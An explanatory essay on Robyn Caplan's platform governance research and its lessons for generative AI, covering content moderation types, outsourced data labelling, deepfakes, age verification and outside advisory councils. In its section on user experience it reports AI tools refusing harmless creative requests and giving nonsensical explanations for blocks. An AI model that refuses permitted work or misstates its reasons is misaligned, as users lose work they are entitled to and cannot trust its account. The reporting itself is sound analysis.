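# Robyn Caplan on platform governance and its lessons for generative AI

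## What has Robyn Caplan said about generative AI?

Robyn Caplan is an assistant professor at Duke University who studies how social media companies make and enforce rules about what people may post. She earned a degree in psychology and philosophy at the University of Toronto, moved to New York in 2009, and worked for digital media companies such as Gawker and America Online while continuing her studies. She earned a master's degree at New York University in 2012 and a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2021. She was a senior researcher at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, from 2015 until she moved to Duke in 2023. She now researches the verified badge, the blue checkmark that platforms put beside some users' names. In Duke Science & Society's question-and-answer profile *Robyn Caplan, Ph.D*, she describes a book she is writing on the badge's history and politics.

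Scholars in this field use *platform governance* to mean both how online platforms such as YouTube or Facebook set and enforce rules for their users and how governments and others govern the platforms. *Content moderation*, the part that users notice, means deciding which material to allow, remove, restrict or make less visible, and carrying out those decisions. Companies usually call the teams and contractors who write and enforce their rules against harmful content and conduct *trust and safety*. Caplan's work in this area includes a typology of companies by whether a small staff, volunteers or a mass workforce moderates content, and a critical study of companies that present their rule-making as shared with outside groups.

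Caplan has written little about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Her Duke University faculty page, *Robyn Caplan*, lists six scholarly works from 2017 to 2025, none of them about it. She co-wrote *Trust Issues* (Amrute, Caplan and colleagues, 2025), a 23-author anthology on trust and technology, but five other people wrote the essay in it that discusses deepfakes. Describing her education to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, she said that her psychology courses had been mostly cognitive science and had left her "primed to think about AI".

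The rest comes mostly from one conversation, the September 2025 episode of Policy 360, the Sanford School's podcast. The school published edited highlights under the title *Will AI Prompt a New Golden Era?*, and only a few paragraphs of them are about AI. It would be unfair to hold each sentence of a podcast conversation to the standard of a journal article, but some of the claims are definite enough to check.

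### Teaching and the production of knowledge

When the host asked what excited her about AI, Caplan said she now assigns harder theory than she used to because students have tools that help them parse it. She thinks people who use the tools correctly can make their work more robust and complete. Duke gives all its undergraduates ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities, according to the university's *AI at Work* (2026). Caplan reported no results from assigning harder theory. Much depends on whether students use the tools correctly. One student may use a chatbot to work out a difficult paragraph, while another reads the chatbot's summary and skips the paragraph, and both can look prepared in class.

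Caplan worried that AI was being oversold. She said a Microsoft study had ranked historians second among the jobs most susceptible to AI, and she took this as a plain misunderstanding of what historians do. Historians conduct interviews and build archives as well as synthesising existing information, and someone who overlooks that work might well expect software to replace them. Caplan called it an "erroneous and strange belief" that all of the information is already online.

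Caplan argues that AI systems depend on what journalists, historians, policy analysts and scholars produce, and that exaggerated claims about replacing these people undermine the institutions that support their work. Presumably this happens because employers and funders stop paying for it, though Caplan did not spell out this step. In her account, future AI systems are then left with no new material to synthesise, which harms the technology as well as society.

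The same passage contains a much stronger claim, "AI cannot produce new knowledge." As a general statement this is false, and mathematics has clear counterexamples. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. One of its results was a new procedure for multiplying two matrices, in this case four-by-four grids of complex numbers. The mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49 multiplications of individual numbers, while AlphaEvolve's takes 48. Like Strassen's method, it can be used as a building block for multiplying larger matrices.

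Another example is FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that also used a language model to search for programs. In 2023 it made progress on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can pick from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. This counts against Caplan's sentence unless one holds that mathematics only works out what the axioms already contain, in which case human mathematicians have never produced new knowledge either.

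Both results came before the podcast, but Caplan's argument does not really depend on the sentence they refute. It depends on the narrower claim that some knowledge begins with material nobody has collected yet, and that AI systems do not collect it. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can hold everything needed to find and check a result. It cannot hold a retired social media moderator's memories until somebody finds that person and writes down what they say, or the contents of a box of letters until somebody scans them. AI systems cannot recover such material by reasoning over existing text.

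Empirical social science falls somewhere between these cases. Stanford University's *The most exciting time to be a social scientist* (2026) describes an April 2026 workshop where researchers presented workflows, experiments and replications that AI had made possible in under a year. Every speaker agreed that the tools change how research gets done. A replication can yield a new finding, so AI contributes more than "synthesis" there. But a replication also usually starts from a study that people designed and data they gathered. Caplan's point therefore holds up better as a claim about gathering data than about thinking.

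Chatbots may even take on some of the gathering, since nothing prevents one from questioning a witness. But it takes an institution to find the witness, persuade them to talk, and keep the recording where others can consult it in thirty years, and Caplan was worried about institutions. Whether overselling has begun to weaken them is an empirical question, and she offered no figures on it.

### Deepfakes

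Deepfakes are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to appear real. Caplan explained the technique as a contest between two algorithms, in which one generates a fake and the other tries to detect it, repeating until the result is real enough. This is a generative adversarial network, the method behind many early deepfakes. Most newer image and video generators instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture.

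Caplan said that people have talked about deepfakes as a looming crisis since about 2016, but that they "have never become the crisis we thought they would be". She did not say in the published highlights which crisis she meant, and whether she is right depends heavily on that.

If she meant fabricated videos deciding elections, her view that the alarm was out of proportion to events has decent support. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in elections collected by WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote a paper on the subject called "Pyrite or Panic?", discussed what did and did not happen with deepfakes in the 2024 elections on a Lawfare podcast in September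 2025. He also discussed how law and institutions might respond with less focus on the technology.

I would be wrong, though, to treat this as settled.

A journalist's collection includes only the cases that somebody noticed, and *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) still described the empirical evidence on how deepfakes circulate during major political events as limited. The technology has also changed since most of that evidence was collected. The computer scientist Lyu (2026) wrote in January that deepfakes had improved dramatically over the previous year, so much that ordinary people cannot tell them from authentic recordings in many everyday settings, such as low-resolution video calls. A quiet 2024 is therefore weaker evidence about later elections than it would be if deepfakes had not improved.

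If Caplan meant deepfakes in general, the remark looks wrong, because deepfakes have caused serious harm outside election campaigns. An EarthSky article lists misinformation, targeted harassment and financial scams among the harms so far. In their anthology, Amrute and colleagues describe AI-generated images that misled Los Angeles residents about the extent of the 2025 fires.

Sexual deepfakes are the hardest case for her. A person who finds a fake nude image of themselves circulating at school or work is harmed even if nobody believes it is real, so the public's growing scepticism about images does not protect them. The coverage collected in Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media* includes a study of 29 AI "undressing" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and analysis of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made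 ones. Neither the number of apps nor the law shows how many victims there are, but the law is notable because Congress does not often legislate on technology.

### Verification and anonymity

Caplan spoke with most authority about her own research subject, identity verification, which can mean checking that an account belongs to a particular person, to a real human, or to someone of a given age. In Data & Society's *A Working History of the Verified Internet* (2024), she described studying how fifteen companies had used verified badges over fifteen years, and interviewing people who held them. Her interviews overlapped with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in October 2022. Musk began selling the blue check, which had been free, to anyone for $7.99 a month, and impersonators soon bought checks and posed as companies such as Eli Lilly and Nintendo.

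Caplan found that the badge's meaning had never been stable for anyone, so Musk did not ruin a reliable signal. The badge confirmed identity, but it also marked status, and companies used it as a compromise between an internet open to everybody and one that preserved the standing of celebrities, governments and the press. This finding is about platforms and does not address AI.

On the podcast, she said that the check platforms once ran on a few prominent users may become a requirement for everyone. Age laws are the main way this could happen. Children often have no identity documents, so a website that must keep them out ends up asking adults to prove that they are adults. One common alternative to documents is an AI system that estimates age from a face. In *The Future (and Past) of Child Online Safety Legislation*, Diktas, Howery and Caplan (2025) considered such systems likely to be inaccurate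 because of racial and gender bias in facial recognition.

In 2026, the United States has moved some way in the direction she predicted. The House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 on June 29 to pass the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is harmful to minors, Brookings reported. The bill's prospects in the Senate are uncertain. Illinois has gone further on social media, with a law that requires companies to verify ages through the operating system of the user's device, according to Newsweek. New York's rules, due to take effect in January 2027, set standards for minimizing the personal data collected during age checks. Her prediction about "everybody on the internet" still extrapolates from laws like these, though not wildly.

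Her other example comes from the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also backs World, formerly known as Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency and issues each person a digital credential showing that they are a unique human being. Caplan said the project had been scanning irises particularly in Northern Africa and Argentina, and she described it as a proof of concept for a world passport system that Altman believes will be necessary. The comparison with a passport is a little loose, because a passport ties a face to a name and a nationality, while a credential like World's can in principle show that an account belongs to one living person without revealing which one. That difference matters to anyone who wants to preserve anonymity and still keep out bots, but the published highlights don't cover it.

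Caplan does not think any of these systems will end the contest between checkers and forgers. She starts her course with medieval messengers, who carried insignia to prove that they came from another kingdom. Impostors copied the insignia, and the kingdoms had to invent new ones. People also try to sell valuable credentials. One of her students investigated a market on Reddit for referrals to Raya, an exclusive dating service.

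She said she does not disagree with verification itself, because there is already "no real privacy online", as people can be traced through their internet address and ordinary patterns of behaviour. This is consistent with her concern about losing anonymity if anonymity depends on how much effort it takes to identify someone. Tracing a person through an internet address takes time and a reason to bother, and most people who look something up never attract that attention, whereas verification applies to all of them before they have read anything.

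Caplan was thinking of young people with marginalised identities who search for information about who they are. Some of them will not search if they expect to have to identify themselves first, even if nobody would ever look at the record. She objected largely to the timing. Legislators are building these checks, she argued, just when libraries and other sources of information are also coming under restriction, and when it may be "more important than ever" to preserve anonymity online. She asked policymakers to balance the harms but did not say where the balance lies for a system like World.

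## Who writes and enforces the rules for what a model may say?

At large social media companies, the people who write the content rules seldom apply them. Caplan's 2018 report *Content or Context Moderation* examines this division of labour. She interviewed representatives of ten major platforms and sorted the companies into three types.

Small companies use *artisanal* moderation. At Vimeo, Medium, Patreon and Discord, which were small at the time, employees judged cases by hand, and the same group tended to write and enforce the rules. The usual team had between 5 and 200 people, according to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom. Wikimedia and Reddit use *community-reliant* moderation, which leaves most enforcement to volunteers, who can add rules for their own part of the site as long as they follow the general ones. Facebook and Google use *industrial* moderation, in which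 a policy team writes the rules, a separate and much larger workforce enforces them, and software does a growing share of the flagging and removal. Facebook alone expected to have 20,000 people on its moderation team by the end of 2018.

The types differ in how much attention they can pay to context. The same slur can be an attack in one post and a joke among friends in another, and somebody who knows the community can usually tell which. A company with thousands of reviewers can't count on that knowledge, so it writes narrower rules that different reviewers would apply in the same way. Users get more consistent treatment, but some lose posts that did no harm. Caplan found that each type balances context and consistency differently, depending on its resources and organisation. Companies also change type as they grow, and Facebook and Google were both artisanal in their early days.

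Trust and safety professionals have adopted and amended her typology. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Policy Models* treats artisanal versus industrial as one scale and centralised versus community-reliant as another, because Reddit has both volunteers and a large professional operation. It also notes that industrial companies still do some artisanal work. For example, reviewers may apply a simple rule to decide whether a post contains a threat, and then a more careful process determines whether the threat is credible.

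Much of the industrial workforce doesn't work for the platform. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) describes how platform companies outsource a large part of moderation to countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, while the guidelines come mostly from the Global North.

### From a rule to an answer

Caplan did not study AI companies, so applying her types to them goes beyond her findings. But an AI company also has to turn a general rule into millions of particular decisions. We can follow one rule, such as a rule about violence in fiction, through the company and ask who decides at each step.

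The rules start in the usage policy, where a company publishes what customers may do with its models. The company's own staff normally write it. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected such policies, including one in which You.com, an AI search and chat service, forbade content that depicts "gratuitous violence". Whoever enforces that rule has to decide which violence is gratuitous.

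Some developers deal with that kind of question in a model behaviour document, which describes how the model should respond and which they use to guide training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. Employees write these too, sometimes after consulting the public. Of the work done at an AI company, writing these documents most resembles Caplan's artisanal approach, because a fairly small group can discuss a murder scene in a novel until it agrees. The group's conclusions then apply to everyone who uses the model.

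A developer has to train a model to follow written rules. In the most common method, people write sample answers or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The developer writes the instructions for this work, but outside workers often make the individual judgements. Google has used contracted raters from several firms to check whether its models' responses are safe, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. A rater who thinks a description of a stabbing is too graphic marks that answer down, even if the people who wrote the rules would have allowed it.

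Developers also have models do some of this judging. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles, so humans don't have to label the harmful ones. This narrows the gap Caplan found between writing rules and applying them because fewer people are involved in applying them, but it also removes people who might have noticed that a principle didn't make sense.

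The finished model usually works alongside automated filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request, the model's answer or both. The company running the service decides what the filters should block, though it may have bought a filter, or the labelled examples used to train it, from someone else. Human reviewers may look at what the filters flag. Adobe's policy for its image generator, Firefly, mentioned "available technologies, vendors, or processes" for checking output, which doesn't specify whether an employee, a contractor or a program checks the output.

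Appeals are the last step, if the company offers them. The company decides these too, and it may again leave the first decision to software. A Midjourney user who appealed a blocked image request reported getting a message that the "AI moderator" had found that the request probably broke the rules.

Caplan's community-reliant type has almost no counterpart in generative AI. Gao and colleagues were surprised that only five of the 14 tools they studied told users how to report bad output in general, since platforms depend heavily on users' reports. I think this is because a post on Reddit has many readers who may object to it, while a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who asked for it.

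### The contractors

One well-documented case of outsourced labelling predates ChatGPT's release. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. OpenAI wanted a program that could recognise violent, hateful and sexually abusive text, so that it could check ChatGPT's output and clean the training data of later models. Such a program learns from labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total.

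About three dozen people did the labelling. Workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that. Sama gave a higher range, up to $3.74, and said the contract rate also had to cover its other costs. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling.

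Caplan's argument is best illustrated by a labeller who came across a story that begins with a rape and later makes the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document, though OpenAI may have replied another way. The Trust & Safety Professional Association explains that in an artisanal company, moderators and policy staff might meet every week to discuss cases like this. The labeller worked for Sama, so she had to ask a different company, and she had many other passages to label. If she guessed, her guess became training data for the detector, and so a very small part of OpenAI's policy.

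Instructions sent to Kenya could also go wrong. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama said OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work had started. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and called the matter a miscommunication. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned.

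The Information reported that labelling firms now also hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering. At some AI developers, individual teams or researchers sign their own contracts with these firms, whereas OpenAI has a central data team that manages them. A researcher who signs a contract probably also writes the raters' instructions, and so makes policy without belonging to a policy team.

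Developers also make promises about pay. In an AFP report reposted by Casilli (2025) in *New Report by AFP*, Anthropic said it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, and OpenAI said it has strict rules for subcontractors on fair compensation and safety. Outsiders can seldom check such promises because AI companies rarely say whom they hire. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, used public sources to trace at least 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, had assessed four of the 30 suppliers, and all scored below five out of ten.

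The suppliers have little power to push back. Appen, a labelling firm, got roughly 30 per cent of its revenue from Google when Google ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency.

Sama was still doing this kind of work in 2026, training AI systems for Meta. In April it announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended the engagement, as Arends (2026) reported in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. One of the workers had earned about $230 a month before tax, roughly the same in dollars as junior labellers on the OpenAI project four years earlier, who received a basic salary of $170 and a bonus of around $70 for explicit material. Her job was different, however, and one salary is weak evidence about an industry. She said that everything except time tracking ran on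 Meta's software. Meta thus shaped her working day closely, though its position was that Sama employed her.

### What users run into

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when users don't get what they ask for. They first analysed the policies of 14 web-based tools from US companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected most of the policies in September 2024 and the last two sets that December. The rules were spread across 44 web pages.

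Seven of the 14 tools disclosed automated detection and five disclosed human review. Twelve made users responsible for what they typed and what the tool produced. Only five clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked requests.

For the second study, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter". They kept 1,123 relevant posts about creative work with six of the tools and analysed a random 130 of them, along with 3,839 comments. Users of all six tools gave examples of the systems blocking malicious requests, and also complained that the systems ignored context, for instance by treating a horror story as a threat of harm. Users of five of the tools reported inconsistent decisions, poor explanations and blocks on harmless requests. One person could not use the word "headshot"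 to ask for a portrait. Another found that an image generator blocked a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but allowed a wedding between two other superheroes. A third waited five months to get an account back.

These posts show that such failures happened, but not how often. A search for the word "censor" finds people who feel censored, and users whose stories came out fine have no reason to post about them. Successful attempts to get something harmful past a filter are equally hard to count, because the users may prefer to keep quiet. The tools have also changed a great deal since October 2024, when the researchers gathered the posts.

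### Rules that act before the answer exists

The comparison with platforms works well for filters, account bans and appeals, but not for training. A platform mostly judges posts that people have already made, so it can review a post, decide what to do with it and, at least in principle, restore it later. Training changes what a model tends to write. Before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT denied more than 250,000 requests for images of political campaigns. On Facebook, a moderator would have had to find and remove such images after someone posted them, whereas ChatGPT never made them.

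This makes some rules very hard to see. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something happened. Some of the Reddit users described a subtler effect: the model wrote the story they wanted but made it bland or cheerful. Gao and colleagues attributed this mainly to training in widely accepted values, and distinguished it from moderation. The user has no decision to appeal, since no one made one about that particular story. Asking the model for its reasons may not help either. Users found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave nonsensical explanations for blocked content, and one pointed out that ChatGPT has no information about why a filter was triggered.

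A tired moderator who misreads a post takes down one post, but a tired rater who misreads an answer affects the model's later answers to similar requests. The effect is small because many other ratings also influence the model. A badly worded instruction is more serious when it leads all the raters to make the same mistake.

The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes that policies for machines tend to be much simpler than policies for people, because automated systems typically can't handle nuance. This is less true of a language model, which can read a long policy and the whole conversation before it answers, and which has no quota. That works in the AI companies' favour, because such a model might escape part of Caplan's trade-off by judging every case in the same way while still considering its context. It would still lack any information the conversation leaves out. Like a human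 contractor, it can't tell whether a person who asks about poisons is really writing a detective novel.

### Different rules for different customers

In 2020, Caplan and the platform scholar Tarleton Gillespie showed that YouTube had several sets of rules rather than one. They studied *demonetisation*, YouTube's practice of withholding advertising revenue from a video while leaving it online, using six interviews and 90 videos that creators had made about it.

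They called YouTube's arrangement *tiered governance*. Creators who shared in the advertising revenue had to meet "advertiser-friendly" guidelines on top of the rules for everyone else. YouTube also treated these creators differently from one another. Those with more than 100,000 subscribers had a manager at YouTube, and popular creators used such contacts as an informal way to get decisions changed. Small creators had few ways to contest a decision. YouTube could also change the boundaries between tiers at any time, and in early 2018 it raised the entry requirements and dropped many small channels from the programme.

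Creators who got no explanation made up their own. One posted the same video under the titles "gay couple" and "straight couple", and reported that only the first lost its advertisements. The Reddit users in Gao's study similarly tried one word after another to find out what had set off the filter.

AI companies have tiers too, and are fairly open about some of them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and those developers above ordinary users. A developer can therefore switch off some things that a user would like, and switch on others. In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that allowed selected government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis.

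Different rules can be fair, since a service for doctors needs to give franker answers about drug doses than a homework helper for children does. Unequal procedure is more troubling, and Caplan and Gillespie found that YouTube gave a better hearing to creators who brought in larger audiences. A company that spends millions on a model probably doesn't have to use the same appeal form as a student with a free account. This is a guess based on how businesses usually treat large customers, and Gao and colleagues did not study the rules for developers.

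### Dependence and sameness

A business that builds on another company's model also depends on that company's decisions, much as publishers once depended on Facebook's. *Isomorphism through algorithms* (2018), by Caplan and danah boyd, examines how the publishers' dependence affected the news industry. *Isomorphism* is a sociological term for the way organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. The paper takes three causes of it from earlier work: pressure from an organisation that the others depend on, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional norms.

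Facebook put pressure on news organisations by changing the algorithm that ranked items in users' feeds. When it acted against "click-baiting" headlines in August 2014, the website Upworthy lost 46 per cent of its traffic from Facebook in two months. Its head, Eli Pariser, responded by measuring success by how long people stayed with an article, which was closer to Facebook's own measure. Caplan and boyd's example of imitation was Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company that renamed itself "tronc" and advertised its use of machine learning. Norms changed as journalists learned to describe the worth of their work in clicks and shares. The evidence is strongest for the pressure. Caplan and boyd acknowledged that some news organisations adapted less than others, and that nobody knew how much of the change in journalism Facebook itself had caused.

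A similar pressure clearly exists in AI. Writing about platforms with Aufderheide and other colleagues in *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (2020), Gillespie described "stacks" in which one service must obey another's rules, as when a mobile app has to satisfy Apple to stay in its store. Microsoft's Copilot made images with OpenAI's DALL-E, so its users were subject to both Microsoft's code of conduct and whatever OpenAI had built into the model. The person who wanted an image of Batman marrying Catwoman had no way of knowing which company's rules had blocked it.

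It is harder to say whether the pressure makes businesses alike. Thirteen of the 14 tools in Gao's study banned the same four broad kinds of content: harmful, misleading, rights-violating, and sexual or violent. But many of the tools come from competing companies that train their own models, so dependence on a supplier can't explain much of the similarity. Shared laws probably explain some of it. Imitation may explain more, since Gillespie had noticed that platforms' rules read alike and that policy staff move between companies. A real parallel to Upworthy would be a business that changed its aims because its model supplier had changed a rule, but neither Caplan nor Gao and colleagues looked for one.

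There is also reason to expect a weaker effect than Facebook had. A publisher could not take its Facebook readers elsewhere, whereas a business can often switch to another developer's model, or download one with public weights and run it on its own machines. Switching developers lets a business escape a rule only if the next developer's rules are different, and Gao and colleagues found that developers' main prohibitions were much the same. The exception was NovelAI, a story-writing tool that enforced almost no content moderation.

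## Does consulting outsiders give them power over the rules?

Small teams inside AI companies write most of the rules for their models, but some companies have begun asking outsiders what those rules should be. Social media companies did this earlier. In November 2016, days after the US presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook did not want to be the "arbiters of truth" and would rely on its community and "trusted third parties". Facebook then partnered with fact-checking organisations. Twitter also set up a Trust and Safety Council of nonprofits and researchers in 2016, and Twitch, TikTok and Pinterest later formed councils too.

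In *Networked Platform Governance*, Caplan (2023) studied how companies talk about these arrangements. The title borrows a political science term for rule-making by organisations that depend on one another. In some networks the members deal with each other directly and share control, while in others they all deal with a single organisation that acts as a broker. Caplan argues that platforms built the brokered kind but described it in language that suggests the shared kind.

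### What the companies said

Most of the evidence comes from two 2018 conferences on content moderation, where representatives of 16 companies explained how they made their rules. Caplan searched the transcripts for remarks about partnerships, consultation and feedback, and grouped about 222 excerpts by theme. She compared them with community guidelines, corporate blogs and press coverage.

Many speakers used the language of government. Reddit's head of policy called the site a "federal system", and a Facebook representative compared a regular policy meeting to a "mini-legislative session". They also appealed to democratic values such as consensus and participation. GitHub, a site for sharing code, invited users to propose edits to its policies. But some speakers openly acknowledged limits on outsiders' influence. Twitter's vice president of trust and safety called outside experts and the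 council the "lifeblood" of the process, then said they had a "voice, but not a vote". Facebook had once held a user vote on its terms, but the media scholar Schaefer judged the vote a symbolic gesture.

The third, more practical description of outsiders was as people who knew things the company did not. Pinterest consulted the National Eating Disorder Association on a subject where it lacked expertise. When nobody on Vimeo's team could read the language of a flagged video, moderators looked for clues such as swastikas, or found someone who could read it. YouTube gave "trusted flaggers" tools for reporting many videos at once. In Caplan's terms, these partnerships filled gaps in the companies' resources. Such help may well improve a rule without giving the helper any authority over it.

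Caplan's study is a discourse analysis, which examines what people's choice of words accomplishes. It can show that Twitter publicly placed its advisers below its employees, but not whether the eating disorder association ever changed a rule at Pinterest, because Pinterest's description of a partnership doesn't record what the partner achieved. Caplan says she did not set out to measure effectiveness, and that she used public statements partly because platforms had become hard to study from inside. The speakers were also addressing academics and advocates, an audience likely to approve of consultation.

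Caplan relies on press reports for what happened afterwards. In 2019, members of Twitter's council complained to Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, that they had gone months without updates and that the council had "eroded to practically nothing". Elon Musk dissolved the council by email in December 2022. Caplan worries more that councils work in private, often under nondisclosure agreements, so companies absorb criticism that advocates would once have made in public. She concludes that tightly controlled networks may leave companies less accountable overall. Twitter's council fits that conclusion, but a single case is weak evidence for a general claim.

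### A thousand people and the Model Spec

Caplan's article does not discuss AI companies, so the comparison from here on is not hers. OpenAI uses similar language. *Collective alignment* (2025), its report on a consultation about the Model Spec, the company's model behaviour document, opens by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language. OpenAI gave them requests, each with four possible answers, and they ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for judging them. This gave participants some freedom in how they judged, but only on material OpenAI had chosen. They did not comment on the Spec itself.

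The company then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the model's general sense of what people like rather than from the Spec, because OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the document. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

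Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. It was reasonable not to follow the participants automatically, since a person ranking four answers about politics can't see what would happen if somebody used the model to send persuasive messages to millions. But OpenAI also said that changes were less likely to succeed the higher a rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the firmest rules. OpenAI listed among the study's limitations that it hadn't asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

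OpenAI published the participants' responses, so other researchers can look for the same disagreements and argue that the company drew the wrong lesson from them. The internal review is much harder for them to check, because the responses don't show how the reviewers weighed them against the company's other concerns.

Anthropic had run a more open consultation in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own, which gave them more control over the questions. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. Claude, its commercial model, kept the constitution the company had written, although Anthropic said in 2024 that it had added a principle on disability rights from the exercise.

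### The well-being council

OpenAI's other consultation looks more like a platform's safety council. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announced that the company had chosen a group of researchers in fields such as psychology and child development to advise it in regular meetings. In it, OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make" and did not commit to publishing the council's advice or responding to it.

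Some members had already advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI credits them with the tone of those messages. This is the practical kind of help that Caplan described, and it is worthwhile, because a badly worded message to a frightened parent could do harm.

The erotica plan was a harder test of the council's influence. Sam Altman announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT hours after OpenAI introduced the council, according to The Decoder. The council's eight members later warned unanimously that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to the erotic mode, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide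 coach". At one point the company's age checks were mistaking about 12 per cent of underage users for adults. OpenAI continued developing the feature after the council's warning.

OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pushback from all three groups, while *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) noted that the company was also dropping projects its executives considered peripheral. The council got the outcome it wanted, but this doesn't show whether its advice was decisive or whether investors' concerns would have been enough without it. The public learned of the council's warning through a newspaper. If the members' objections had stayed inside OpenAI, the council would have appeared to outsiders to support whatever the company did next.

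### The case for outside oversight

Members of Meta's Oversight Board draw a more hopeful lesson from social media. Meta launched the Board in 2020. Its 20 members review the company's decisions about posts against Meta's own standards and international human rights law. Meta must obey the Board's rulings to restore or remove a post. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

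Two members, Carozza and Nossel (2025), argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that platforms came to rely on outside experts because scandals had exposed gaps in their knowledge. Companies like Meta drew heavily on them for policies on privacy, terrorist content and COVID-19. Carozza and Nossel argue that AI companies face similar problems of interpretation with much less detailed rules. Meta's published use policy for its AI was just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for its social media. A ban on "disinformation" means little until somebody decides what counts, and a product used around the world needs people who understand local politics.

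Carozza and Nossel criticize token consultation as strongly as Caplan does. They point out that OpenAI's products are available in more than 150 countries, while all the members of its well-being council except one Briton lived in North America. They want companies to pay for wide representation, share data with advisers, protect advisers' independence and take their advice seriously even when following it costs money.

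Their colleagues Yoshino and Lemos (2026) say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an AI version of the Board would need irrevocable funding and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. It should also publish reasoned decisions based on standards that the company can't change for convenience. By the Board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75 per cent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations.

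That figure may overstate the Board's influence. It comes from the Board, it includes partial adoption, and a board that wants to be heard may avoid recommending what Meta would never accept. Still, some concrete changes are behind it. In the podcast episode *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino credited the Board with getting Meta to label manipulated media after a case about a video of Joe Biden. Meta had been free to refuse, so outsiders can evidently change a rule without having the power to decide it, at least when the company has to answer in public.

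Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation from inside Meta, said on the same podcast that senior people there had opposed it and later changed their minds. She said the policy team loved the Board because its members did "all this incredibly hard thinking for them". Her account is good evidence that the advice was useful, and it closely resembles Caplan's point that outsiders fill gaps in a company's resources.

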